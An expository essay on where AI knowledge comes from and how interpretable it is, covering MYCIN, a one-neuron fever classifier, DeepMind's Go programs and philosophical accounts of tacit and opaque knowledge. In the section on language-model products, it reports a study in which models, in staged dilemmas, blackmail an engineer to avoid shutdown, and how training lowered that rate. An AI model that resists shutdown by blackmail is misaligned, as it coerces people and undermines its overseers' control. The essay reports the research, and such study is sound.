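# Interpretability of learned and human-engineered knowledge in machine learning systems

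## Where does the knowledge in an AI system come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems need knowledge to play board games, help with medical diagnosis, translate texts and write software. This knowledge consists of facts about the subject and ways of getting from a question to an answer. Some of it is human-engineered, which means that people deliberately put it into the system as rules, formulas or program code. The rest is learned, which means that the system acquired it by adjusting itself to data or feedback. Most systems in use contain both kinds.

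Interpretability is how well a person can understand what a system's internal parts stand for and how they produce its outputs. Whether a person wrote a piece of knowledge or a machine learned it does not reliably show whether people can understand it. It helps to ask separately who or what produced the knowledge, in what form the system stores it, and who can understand it.

### One piece of knowledge, written and learned

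An if-then rule joins a condition to a conclusion, as in "if the patient's temperature is above 38 °C, then the patient has a fever." An expert system, such as the 1970s medical program MYCIN, uses a separate reasoning procedure to apply a base of hand-written rules like this one. MYCIN's procedure works backwards from a possible conclusion, looking for rules that would support it and checking whether their conditions hold, using further rules where necessary. For example, if a rule for some diagnosis requires fever and a stiff neck, such a procedure would turn to the fever rule and then check the patient's temperature. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act excludes systems based only on rules that people defined.

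In the 1970s, getting rules from human experts became an occupation called knowledge engineering. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes it as an art of applying AI's tools to problems that need experts' knowledge. For a rule that detects fever, the work is trivial. The engineer asks a physician what temperature counts as a fever, the physician answers "above 38 °C", and the engineer types it in.

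A neural network stores its knowledge in its parameters, numbers that are set during training and determine the network's behaviour. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results together with a further number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the neuron's activation, which can serve as input to other neurons. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, though people often call all of them weights.

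The smallest possible network, with one neuron and one input, is enough for the fever example. Its input is the temperature T in °C, its weight is 4 and its bias is −152. The neuron computes z = 4T − 152 and converts z into a probability of fever, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At 38 °C, z is 0 and p is 0.5. At 37.5 °C, p is about 0.12, and at 38.5 °C it is about 0.88. If the program reports a fever whenever p exceeds 0.5, it agrees with the physician's rule at every temperature.

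The neuron learned the values 4 and −152 from data; no engineer chose them. An engineer collected temperature readings, each labelled y = 1 for fever or y = 0 for no fever, and gave the neuron arbitrary starting parameters. Training then used gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error and takes a small step that way. With the usual measure of error for this kind of classifier, each example changes the weight by η(y − p)T and the bias by η(y − p), where η is a small step size. For example, if a feverish patient has a temperature of 38.5 °C, the half-trained neuron gives p = 0.3, and η is 0.001, the weight increases by about 0.027 and the bias by 0.0007. Over many such corrections, the parameters settle at values that fit the labels.

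The number 38 is not one of the learned parameters, but dividing 152 by 4 recovers it. Unlike the rule, the weight also reflects how gradually "no fever" shades into "fever" in the data. A neuron with weight 8 and bias −304 would also switch at 38 °C, but twice as sharply. Learned knowledge can therefore be interpretable. This classifier is readable because it has two parameters and its input has a name. Large networks have millions or billions of parameters, and most of their neurons take their inputs from other neurons that nobody has named.

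The example also shows why the origin of knowledge can be hard to classify. If the physicians who labelled the data were applying the 38-degree convention, gradient descent has recovered a human rule from their labels, so the knowledge is learned even though it came from people.

### Why the field moved towards learning

According to Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, the conventional way of building expert systems assumed that the knowledge existed and that an expert could articulate it to a knowledge engineer. They could not strictly justify either assumption in their own work on computer chip design. *Learning Linear Causal Models* points out that people would also like to use computers and robots in domains where humans have little or no experience, so there may be no expert to interview. Researchers came to call these difficulties the knowledge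 acquisition bottleneck.

Even a willing expert with plenty of experience may be unable to put their knowledge into words. As the polymath Michael Polanyi wrote, "we can know more than we can tell." People recognise a face at once but cannot say how. A physician can state the threshold for fever but may struggle to say what makes a child look ill. The board game Go had many masters, but according to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist managed to write successful heuristics for it by hand. Programs had to learn the game from databases of human play, and later from games against themselves.

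The bottleneck explains why people turned to learning where rules were unavailable. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) went further and argued that learning works better in the long run even where people do have knowledge to offer. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), saw the same pattern repeat through the history of AI. Researchers build their own understanding into a system, and this always helps at first. Then progress levels off, and eventually a general method that can use more computation overtakes the hand-built one. He attributed this to the falling cost of computation, which means that methods able to turn extra computation into better results improve every year, while the supply of human insight does not grow nearly as fast.

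Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods that did much more computation beat some entries that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. He argued that only two families of method seem to scale without limit, search (looking ahead through possible actions) and learning. He concluded that builders should give systems methods for discovering things rather than what people have already discovered.

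These arguments concern performance, but Sutton also held that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If he is right, a successful learned system may have no short description that would help people understand it.

In an essay in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati objected that AI researchers had begun to spurn explicit knowledge even in domains where people have it, including domains that people designed. He accepted that learning was the right approach to recognising faces and voices, for which people have no conscious theory. He mentioned a paper on solving Rubik's Cube by learning from billions of examples, even though the puzzle's rules are simple. He also reported anecdotal evidence that companies convert their standard operating procedures into data so that a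 system can learn them back. A new employee who refused to be told how the firm works, and insisted on inferring it from observation, would be very inefficient.

Defenders of learning argue that human brains are also neural and arrived at explicit knowledge, so learned systems may do the same. Kambhampati answered "perhaps," but said that these systems were far from that point and were already causing problems of safety, bias and interpretability. He traced these problems to letting systems form their own representations from raw data, which gives little reason to expect their reasoning to make sense to people. One of his examples was an approved melanoma detector that was easily misled by surgical ink markings next to harmless moles. He conceded that nobody yet had a fully principled way to combine learning with explicit knowledge.

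Sutton and Kambhampati disagree less than it first appears, because Sutton is predicting which methods will perform best as computation grows, while Kambhampati is considering the resources needed to relearn things that people could have supplied. A series of game-playing programs is relevant to both arguments.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Between 2015 and 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built four programs and removed more engineered knowledge at each step.

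AlphaGo, which beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, learned first from human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on about 30 million positions from games on an internet server until it could predict the human player's move 57.0% of the time. Its input was 48 grids of facts about the position, including how many empty points adjoined each chain of stones and whether a chasing sequence called a ladder would succeed. A network given only the board and the recent moves still reached 55.7%, but the team found that small gains in accuracy made large differences to playing strength. A second, much faster move-picker relied on small patterns of stones and a few handcrafted features. AlphaGo used it to play positions out to the end of the game, and a tree search combined those results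 with the networks' outputs. The team used self-play only after the training on human games, to improve the first network's choice of moves and to train another network to estimate who was winning.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that used no human games, handcrafted features or fast playouts. It began with random parameters and random moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017), writing for general readers in *AlphaGo Zero*, explained that the program became its own teacher. For each position, the network outputs move probabilities p and a forecast v of the result. A search then looks ahead to produce better move probabilities, π, and the finished game supplies the true result z, which is +1 or −1. Gradient descent reduces (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a penalty on large weights. The same procedure set the fever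 classifier's two numbers, but physicians supplied the labels for that classifier, while AlphaGo Zero generates its own.

In Go, at least, imitating people became a handicap for AI systems. After three days of training, the self-taught AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That match alone does not isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison by training an identical network on human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and type of network but had started from human games and kept the handcrafted features.

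The title "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" is an exaggeration, and the paper lists the exceptions. AlphaGo Zero had the complete rules and a scoring method. Its designers also matched the network's layout to the grid of the board and used the symmetry of Go by giving the network rotated and reflected copies of each position.

The next program, AlphaZero, no longer used the symmetries, which chess and shogi (Japanese chess) do not have. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes using one algorithm for Go, chess and shogi and training a separate network for each. Five pieces of human-engineered knowledge remained: the grid layout, the rules, an encoding of moves and special conditions such as castling, the typical number of legal moves (which set the amount of random exploration),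 and a cap on the length of games. The conventional chess programs that AlphaZero challenged evaluated positions with features that grandmasters had helped to craft. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a very similar design, so the search in Sutton's chess example relied on a good deal of human knowledge.

AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, but it had trained on 21 million games and AlphaGo Zero on 4.9 million. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, so a program built with this knowledge can get eight training examples from one position. AlphaZero, unlike AlphaGo Zero, was built without it and may have needed more games as a result.

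MuZero also removed nearly all of the built-in rules. During its search, AlphaZero used a hand-written simulator to find the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced all three functions with a network in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. The network turns the board into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and predicts how a move would change those numbers. It is trained only to forecast good moves, values and rewards accurately. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same method set a new record on a suite of 57 Atari video games without a simulator to plan with.

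Even this program contained some engineered knowledge. It still received a list of legal moves for the actual board position, though not for the positions it simulated. For chess, the designers also lengthened the input from the last 8 board states to the last 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly, a change that relied on their knowledge of the drawing rules. This is a small example of what Kambhampati called smuggling knowledge in through the architecture.

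Dropping human games from training made the Go programs stronger. Dropping the rules left board-game strength about the same but made the method more general, so it could work where nobody can write a simulator. That supports Sutton's view of the value of general methods. Kambhampati's point still holds for chess, where the rules fit on a page and relearning them gained little.

The rules of chess are harder to read in MuZero than in AlphaZero. A programmer could open AlphaZero's simulator and read how a knight moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that MuZero's hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Whatever MuZero has learned about how knights move is spread over its weights, even though any beginner can state the rule.

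### What people write in a language model product

A language model is a network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Products such as Claude and ChatGPT combine such a network with much other material, and the parts have different origins.

| Part | Who or what produces it | Form in the finished product |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: how the neurons connect | Engineers | Program code |
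| Training objective: what counts as an error or a reward | Engineers, sometimes with another trained model supplying the scores | None; it acts only during training |
| Training data | Developers choose it; other people, and increasingly other models, write it | Mostly traces in the weights |
| Behavioural principles | The company's staff | A document, and traces in the weights |
| Instructions | The company, its business customers and users | Plain text that the model receives as input |
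| Tool code, such as a calculator or a search function | Programmers | Program code, with a description for the model |
| Weights | Training | Billions of numbers |

People wrote most of the parts listed in this table and can read them. The architecture contains almost nothing about medicine or French grammar, though, and the instructions contain little more. Nearly everything the product knows about the world is in the last row, the weights. The weights also determine what effect the human-written parts have. An expert system's reasoning procedure applies the fever rule the same way every time, whereas the effect of an instruction such as "be brief" depends on the trained network.

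Training data makes the distinction between engineered and learned knowledge less clear. A chemistry textbook contains human knowledge, but its author was not building an AI system, and the developers who included it in the training data did not write its contents into the model as rules. What the model retains from the book is therefore learned knowledge, even though it came from a human.

Written principles are a clearer case because the people who write them intend to shape the system. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a document it calls a constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to get the constitution's content into the model's weights in *Teaching Claude Why*. They measured success with fictional dilemmas in which the model can reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being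 shut down.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on machine-written documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted the test scenarios.

Another experiment compared ways of teaching by example. The team began with about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a dilemma much like those in the test and did not misbehave. Training on these lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The team then generated new transcripts with an added plain-language instruction, for instance to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules. They deleted the instruction before training, so it could affect the weights only through the examples. The assistant in these transcripts tended to reason about its values as well as behave properly, and training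 on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

The most efficient data, which looked least like the test, consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas. The decisive step in producing the conversations was having Claude reread each one beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the reply to fit. When the researchers left that step out, the misconduct rate was 19 times as high.

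This closely resembles the practice Kambhampati criticised, in which an organisation turns its doctrine into data and has a machine learn it back. His criticism has less force here than it does for Rubik's Cube. No reasoning procedure can execute a principle about honesty the way it executes a threshold of 38 degrees, and Kutasov and colleagues point out that they cannot list every situation in which a model might misbehave. But the drawback he named remains. Anyone can read the constitution, whereas the researchers had to use quizzes and staged temptations to find out how much of it their models had learned, and these tests cover a limited set of situations. The researchers do not fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than conversations do. Their trained models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, which the researchers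 read as a sign that the models had not fully taken on the character the document describes.

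## What do philosophers and engineers mean by explicit, tacit and opaque knowledge?

Philosophers and engineers have several words for the difference between a principle written in Claude's constitution and whatever the model's weights retain of it, including explicit, implicit, tacit, opaque and transparent. These words do not all mark the same distinction. They are easier to compare using two systems that both deal with the locations of landmarks.

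One system is a small rule base for travellers. It contains statements such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is in France", and the rule that a landmark in a city is also in that city's country. A separate reasoning procedure applies the rule. The other system is GPT-J, a language model from 2021 with about six billion weights, which anyone can download. If a user types "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model will probably continue with "Paris".

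### Explicit and implicit knowledge

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called information explicit when a system contains both a structure that expresses it, such as a formula or a string of words, and a mechanism for reading that structure. He called information implicit when it follows logically from something explicit. The rule base therefore contains "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" explicitly, but contains "the Eiffel Tower is in France" only implicitly until the reasoning procedure derives it.

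GPT-J fits neither description well. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that neural networks have no explicit knowledge of rules, because they never consult a store of statements and a single weight generally does not correspond to a single rule. The tower's location is not implicit in Dennett's sense either, because GPT-J has no explicit statements that imply it.

Hand-written programs can also have tendencies that appear nowhere in their code. Dennett's example was a chess program that the designer of a rival program criticized for thinking it should get its queen out early. This description was useful for predicting the program's play, but none of its instructions was about bringing the queen out early. The habit was a by-product of all the instructions together.

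David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, tied explicitness to the work needed to retrieve information. "The cube root of 125" and "5" pick out the same number, but only the numeral gives it without a calculation. Explicitness therefore depends on who is retrieving the information. GPT-J retrieves the Eiffel Tower's location, Paris, in one pass through its layers, but a person could not extract it from a printout of the weights. Budding similarly argues that statements in a database can be explicit to the system that consults them even if an outside observer has no access to them.

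### Fitting a rule and knowing it

Saying that a system's behaviour fits a rule is a weaker claim than saying that the system knows the rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* points out that a cyclist does not need to know the complicated set of equations that describes how they round a corner.

Many different rules can fit the same behaviour. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers may fit both the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. Testing the network on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would rule one out, but the other would still describe only what the network does, not what inside it produces the answers. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised the same problem about grammar in 1970. If speakers cannot state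 the rules of their language, and several sets of rules fit everything they say, it is unclear what makes one set the right one.

Gareth Evans, another philosopher, looked for the answer in causes. His example is an invented language with 100 possible sentences, such as "John is bald", each joining one of ten names to one of ten predicates. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) examines this example in detail. One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence separately. A rival theory gives a meaning to each name and each predicate, and adds that a sentence is true if and only if the thing named satisfies the predicate. The meaning of each sentence is the same under both theories, so questioning a fluent speaker about all 100 would not show which theory describes the speaker better.

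Evans considered a language with ten names and ten predicates, in which each sentence combines one name with one predicate. He held that a speaker tacitly knows the theory of names and predicates if the speaker has 20 internal states, one for each word, that cause the right responses. The response to any sentence involves two of these states, and each state helps cause the responses to ten sentences.

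If an injury destroys the state for "John", the speaker can no longer understand the ten sentences about John but still understands the other 90. If the state for "bald" is destroyed too, the speaker loses 19 sentences in total, because "John is bald" belongs to both groups. Someone who had learned the language as a list of 100 sentences could lose "John is bald" and still understand "John is tall". The two kinds of speaker can also differ in how they learn. Ten sentences are enough to introduce every name and predicate once, and a speaker who acquires the 20 states from them can understand the other 90 without having heard them.

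Wright agreed that such patterns would be highly significant, but doubted that they favoured the theory of names and predicates. One could instead keep the list of 100 meanings and add a claim about causes, such as that a single brain state is involved in every sentence containing "John". Wright also noticed that the theory has 21 axioms, while Evans counted 20 states. The extra axiom is the rule for joining names to predicates, which Evans's definitions build into the states for individual words. These objections are serious if the aim is a theory of meaning. For someone who wants to know how a system works, the claim about causes is the valuable part, because it lets them predict which sentences will fail together.

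The travel rule base has shared parts of this kind. If a programmer deletes "Paris is in France", the program can no longer place any Paris landmark in France, but its answers about Germany do not change. The programmer could instead have entered the country of each landmark separately, and each deletion would then affect only one landmark. Both versions are human-written and explicit, but only the first has Evans's structure.

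Evans distinguished tacit knowledge from belief. A rat that became sick after eating a food will avoid it afterwards, and this avoidance is the only way its "belief" that the food is poisonous shows. A person with the same belief might avoid the food, keep it away from the family or eat a little every day to build up resistance. Beliefs combine with many different desires, whereas the state for "John" only helps the speaker understand sentences about John. Evans's notion of tacit knowledge is more technical than Polanyi's, which covers an expert's unspoken skill whatever its causal structure.

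### Does a language model have tacit knowledge?

The philosopher Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into three conditions that a neural network could meet or fail, and Budding applies them to language models.

Davies's condition of semantic description is that the system's inputs and outputs must stand for something. Language models meet this condition easily, because their inputs and outputs are words. The main condition, causal systematicity, is that inputs with a shared pattern of meaning must share a mechanism that leads from them to their outputs. Davies called such a mechanism a causal common factor. For GPT-J, causal systematicity would mean that one mechanism handles "The Eiffel Tower is in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and every other prompt about where the tower is. The condition of syntactic structure is that these inputs must have some physical property in common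 that triggers the mechanism.

Davies thought that typical networks failed this last condition. They represent a word as a pattern of activation across many neurons, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no single property that could engage a common mechanism.

Budding replies that the patterns need only be close, not identical. A language model's embedding layer turns each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. The model is therefore likely to process similar inputs in similar ways. This is plausible, but closeness comes in degrees and does not by itself show that two inputs use the same mechanism. Budding accepts that this is difficult to confirm, so the argument depends mostly on experiments that change the network and observe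 what happens.

In such an experiment, changing how a network responds to one prompt should not affect its answers to the others if it has memorised each prompt with its answer. If the network instead has a shared mechanism for the Eiffel Tower's location, changing that mechanism should change its answers to all prompts about the location, but not to unrelated prompts.

Budding relies on a 2022 study of GPT-J by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They corrupted the network's activations until it gave wrong answers, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the right answer back. This pointed to certain components in the middle layers. When they altered the weights of one such component so that the network would associate the Eiffel Tower with Rome, the new answer usually carried over to paraphrases of the prompt, and answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same. Budding concludes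 that the evidence for tacit knowledge is compelling but preliminary.

The edit resembles the injury in Evans's example, except that the researchers chose where to make it. It also altered only one fact, in many wordings, whereas losing "John" removes ten different facts about John. A closer equivalent would be to remove everything the network associates with the Eiffel Tower and check that the tower's height and builder disappear along with its location.

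It is also unclear where the fact is stored. Budding reports that Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023 and found that edits in other places succeeded about as often. A successful edit therefore suggests that prompts about the same fact share some processing, but it does not show that the fact was stored where the researchers made the edit. The fact may be spread over several layers. Neurons involved in one fact may also be involved in unrelated ones, which could explain why some edits had side effects. In addition, GPT-J is an early model. Budding thinks it reasonable to assume that better models also have tacit knowledge, but did not test any.

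Some of what these networks do with facts may go beyond tacit knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davies held that tacit knowledge is cut off from the knower's other knowledge, so the knower does not draw inferences from it. Budding describes a network that was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and then described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. If edits regularly spread to consequences like this one, the fact functions less like the rat's aversion and more like a person's belief. Budding leaves open whether it counts as knowledge in any stronger sense.

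Budding also separates two reasons for calling a rule tacit. It may be tacit only because people need special tools to find it, in which case they could eventually describe it in words. Or its meaning may be impossible to describe even in principle. The possible descriptions depend partly on the observer's concepts, since a specialist may have a term for something that has no name in ordinary language.

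### Opaque to whom, and why

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defines opacity relative to an observer. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the things that bear on whether its results deserve belief. It is essentially opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible to know them all.

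By this definition, the travel rule base may be opaque to a new employee and become transparent once the employee has read it. GPT-J is opaque to everyone at present. Whether it is essentially opaque depends on what counts as relevant. If all six billion weights are relevant, GPT-J is essentially opaque, because no human being can know them all, but if an accurate summary would be enough, its opacity could be temporary.

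Humphreys first applied the idea to computer simulations. He later adapted it to neural networks and called it representational opacity, as Ratti (2026) describes in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. People do not know in detail how a network builds its representations. The representations are also hard to interpret, because many neurons help to represent each feature of the input and each neuron helps to represent many features. Ratti gives the example of brain scans. A psychiatrist who helps to design a model's inputs might choose the thickness of the cortex, which colleagues can discuss and criticise, but a network that constructs its own inputs from the pixels may use quantities that mean nothing to a psychiatrist. Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado wondered whether some of these representations might be permanently unknowable.

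Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of technology, classified opacity by its causes. A company or government may keep a system secret. People may lack the training to read code. Or machine learning may optimise over so many variables that its workings don't match the way people reason. An insurer's rule base can be opaque for either of the first two reasons. Publishing the rules would help with the first, and teaching people to program would help with the second. GPT-J's weights are already public and many people have the training to inspect them, so its remaining opacity comes from the third cause.

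### Transparent in which respect

The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of knowledge a person can have of a computer system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that lead from input to output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the data and hardware involved. A programmer can get the first two by reading the travel rule base, and much of the third from a log of the rules the program applied.

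In GPT-J, "algorithm" can mean either the published code or the procedure encoded in the weights. The code describes how to combine inputs with weights, and programmers understand it, but with random weights it would run and produce gibberish. The procedure that leads from the Eiffel Tower to Paris is in the trained weights, and nobody fully understands how it works. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) attributes this to the network developing its algorithm by itself during training. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the one-neuron fever classifier also got its parameters from training, and its rule can be recovered with a single division.

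In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) distinguish the training of a network from the trained model. The model is opaque, but the steps of training are well understood, and students in introductory courses often program them.

They contrast such models with the program that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used in 1977 to prove the Four Colour Theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving neighbouring regions the same colour. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to checking 1,834 graphs, which took a supercomputer over a month. No mathematician could check the whole computation by hand, but the program did what Appel and Haken would have done themselves, only faster, and they could in principle have said at any moment which graph it was testing and how.

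Duede and Davey then imagine that someone trains a neural network on graphs with known answers. The network has never made a mistake, and after a minute or so it reports that all 1,834 graphs can be coloured with four colours. They argue that this would not give anyone the kind of mathematical knowledge that Appel and Haken had, because nobody could say how the network evaluated any of the graphs. Their solution is to have an opaque model write a proof and a transparent program check it. People can then know that the theorem is true even if the proof is too long for them to read and they do not know how the model found it.

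Humphreys and Creel would classify some systems differently, including the Four Colour program. If every step of its month of computing is relevant to trusting the result, the program is essentially opaque to humans in Humphreys's sense, because nobody can know all the steps. It is fully transparent on Creel's functional and structural levels.

Engineers often say that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) questioned this by distinguishing three properties that they might have in mind:

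- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the learning algorithm well enough to predict its behaviour, for instance by proving that it will always arrive at a unique solution.

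The small rule base is both simulatable and decomposable, and GPT-J is neither. If the rule base grew to 100,000 rules, each rule might still make sense alone, but nobody could hold them all in mind. Lipton noted that simulatability also depends on whether one measures the size of the model or the computation needed for one prediction, since a very large decision tree may use only a short path for any given case. He concluded that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

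Algorithmic transparency does not apply to the rule base, which has no learning algorithm. Lipton denied that deep learning has it, meaning that nobody can guarantee in advance that the training procedure will work on a new problem. Duede and Davey call the training of networks algorithmically transparent, but they mean that people know the steps of the procedure. They use "algorithmic" for Creel's functional level.

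His account of decomposability requires each input to make sense on its own, which rules out some models with heavily engineered inputs. An expert who combines several measurements into one elaborate quantity may improve a model but make it harder to interpret. Simple inputs do not guarantee a sound interpretation either. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

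Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, object that discussions of this kind confuse explaining with understanding. They argue that a network's output remains explainable however complex the network becomes. In one of their examples, a steel ball rolls across a table because someone has brought a magnet near it. That fact and a law about iron and magnets explain the movement. Replacing the law with several more detailed ones would make the explanation harder to follow, but it would still be an explanation. Similarly, GPT-J's input, weights and arithmetic explain why it answered "Paris". For Erasmus and colleagues, interpretation means turning one explanation into another that people understand better, and it may be partial or approximate.

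This is a useful correction to the claim that networks have no explanations, but a patient who asks why a program recommended an operation will still learn nothing from several billion numbers.

### When opacity matters

Duede argues that scientists can make sound discoveries with networks they do not understand. He relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are correct.

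In his best example, mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometry of knots and their algebraic properties, one of which is a number called the signature. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric measurements. The network was right about 78% of the time, when chance would have given 25%, so a connection probably existed. The team then measured which inputs had the greatest effect on the network's error, and three stood out. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. Specially constructed knots disproved their first guess. The revised version is a theorem about every hyperbolic knot K:

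|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, c is a constant, and vol and inj are the volume and injectivity radius, two more geometric measurements. The theorem limits how far twice the signature can be from the slope. It has an ordinary proof that does not depend on the network.

Duede argues that the team was not interpreting the network when it worked out which inputs mattered, because inputs are transparent to begin with and the mathematicians could have found the important ones by trying different combinations, though more slowly.

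Duede's other example is predicting where earthquake aftershocks will occur. Existing theory did this poorly, scoring 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while a network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Duede argues that the improved theory is justified because it agrees with basic physics and predicts aftershocks better than the old one. Discovery and justification are less cleanly separated here than in the knot example, because the researchers chose the three quantities for their match with the network's forecasts and no proof can confirm the theory afterwards.

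Duede accepts that opacity remains a problem when the network's output is the finding, as in a medical diagnosis. Ratti is less concerned and says that how much opacity matters depends on the goal. In cancer research, a network with very many variables may be useless to a biologist who wants to explain how a tumour develops, because nobody can match its parts to genes and processes. If the goal is only to sort tumours into types, researchers can check the results against clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti also points out that people still choose the problem, the data and the measure of success. For example, they decide whether missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm.

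But relying on predictions is safe only if the tests are good. Budding describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark on the photographs. Its developers did not notice, because the test pictures came from the same collection and had the same watermark. An opaque system can pass its tests by using a cue that will not work elsewhere, so opacity can matter even to someone who wants only correct answers.

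### Origin and readability

Most of these definitions do not mention where knowledge came from. Dennett and Kirsh were concerned with its form and how easily a system can use it, Evans and Davies with causes inside the system, and Creel with what a person knows about the system. Humphreys's general definition of opacity and Lipton's simulatability and decomposability also leave out origin. Only three of the definitions involve the origin of knowledge. Burrell's mismatch of scale is a product of machine learning, Lipton's algorithmic transparency is a property of the learning procedure, and Humphreys's representational opacity arises partly because the computer builds the representations rather than a person.

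Origin and readability can therefore vary independently. In the table, "readable" means that a trained person with full access could follow how the system gets from input to output. This definition leaves out secrecy and lack of training, which can make any system opaque.

| Origin | Readable | Not readable |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered | The travel rule base | A hand-written rule list too long and tangled for anyone to follow |
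| Learned | The one-neuron fever classifier | GPT-J |

The readable, learned cell includes real systems as well as toy examples. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. The fever classifier uses the same method with fewer inputs. Some systems fit more than one cell. For example, a programmer could read every line of Dennett's chess program and still not find its habit of bringing the queen out early.

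## How far can hand-written knowledge be inspected and explained?

MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, is a useful test of how readable engineered knowledge can be, because its builders wanted physicians to question its advice. It tried to identify the organisms causing a serious infection and then recommended drugs. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a version with 200 rules, and by 1978 there were almost 500.

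### Asking "why" and "how"

Under one of MYCIN's rules, if an organism is gram-negative (a result in a standard staining test) and round, there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*, the group of bacteria that includes the meningococcus. The program stored this rule as LISP code but could print it in English. MYCIN's developers built the rules from a library of 60 standard functions (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977, *Methods for Generating Explanations*). Each function had a template sentence with blanks, and programmers had written a phrase for each medical property to fill them. The program could therefore print a new rule made from the same parts without anyone writing English text for it.

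MYCIN usually works backwards from a possible conclusion, a method called backward chaining. According to *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, the program checks its data first, then tries its rules, and prompts the user for an answer if no rule can help.

In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN has to identify a gram-negative, rod-shaped organism. The *Neisseria* rule cannot apply, because the organism is not round. Rule 3 might identify it, but requires the organism's category. Rule 37 can supply a category if four conditions hold, and MYCIN has already established three. The fourth is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. No rule can determine whether that is true, so MYCIN displays a question for the physician.

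When MYCIN asks a question, the physician can type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then prints its current goal, finding the organism's category, followed by rule 37. It lists the rule's three established conditions separately from the one still in doubt, then the conclusion, with 0.8 evidence, that the organism belongs to the family that includes *E. coli*. If the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and prints rule 3, which uses the category to help identify the organism.

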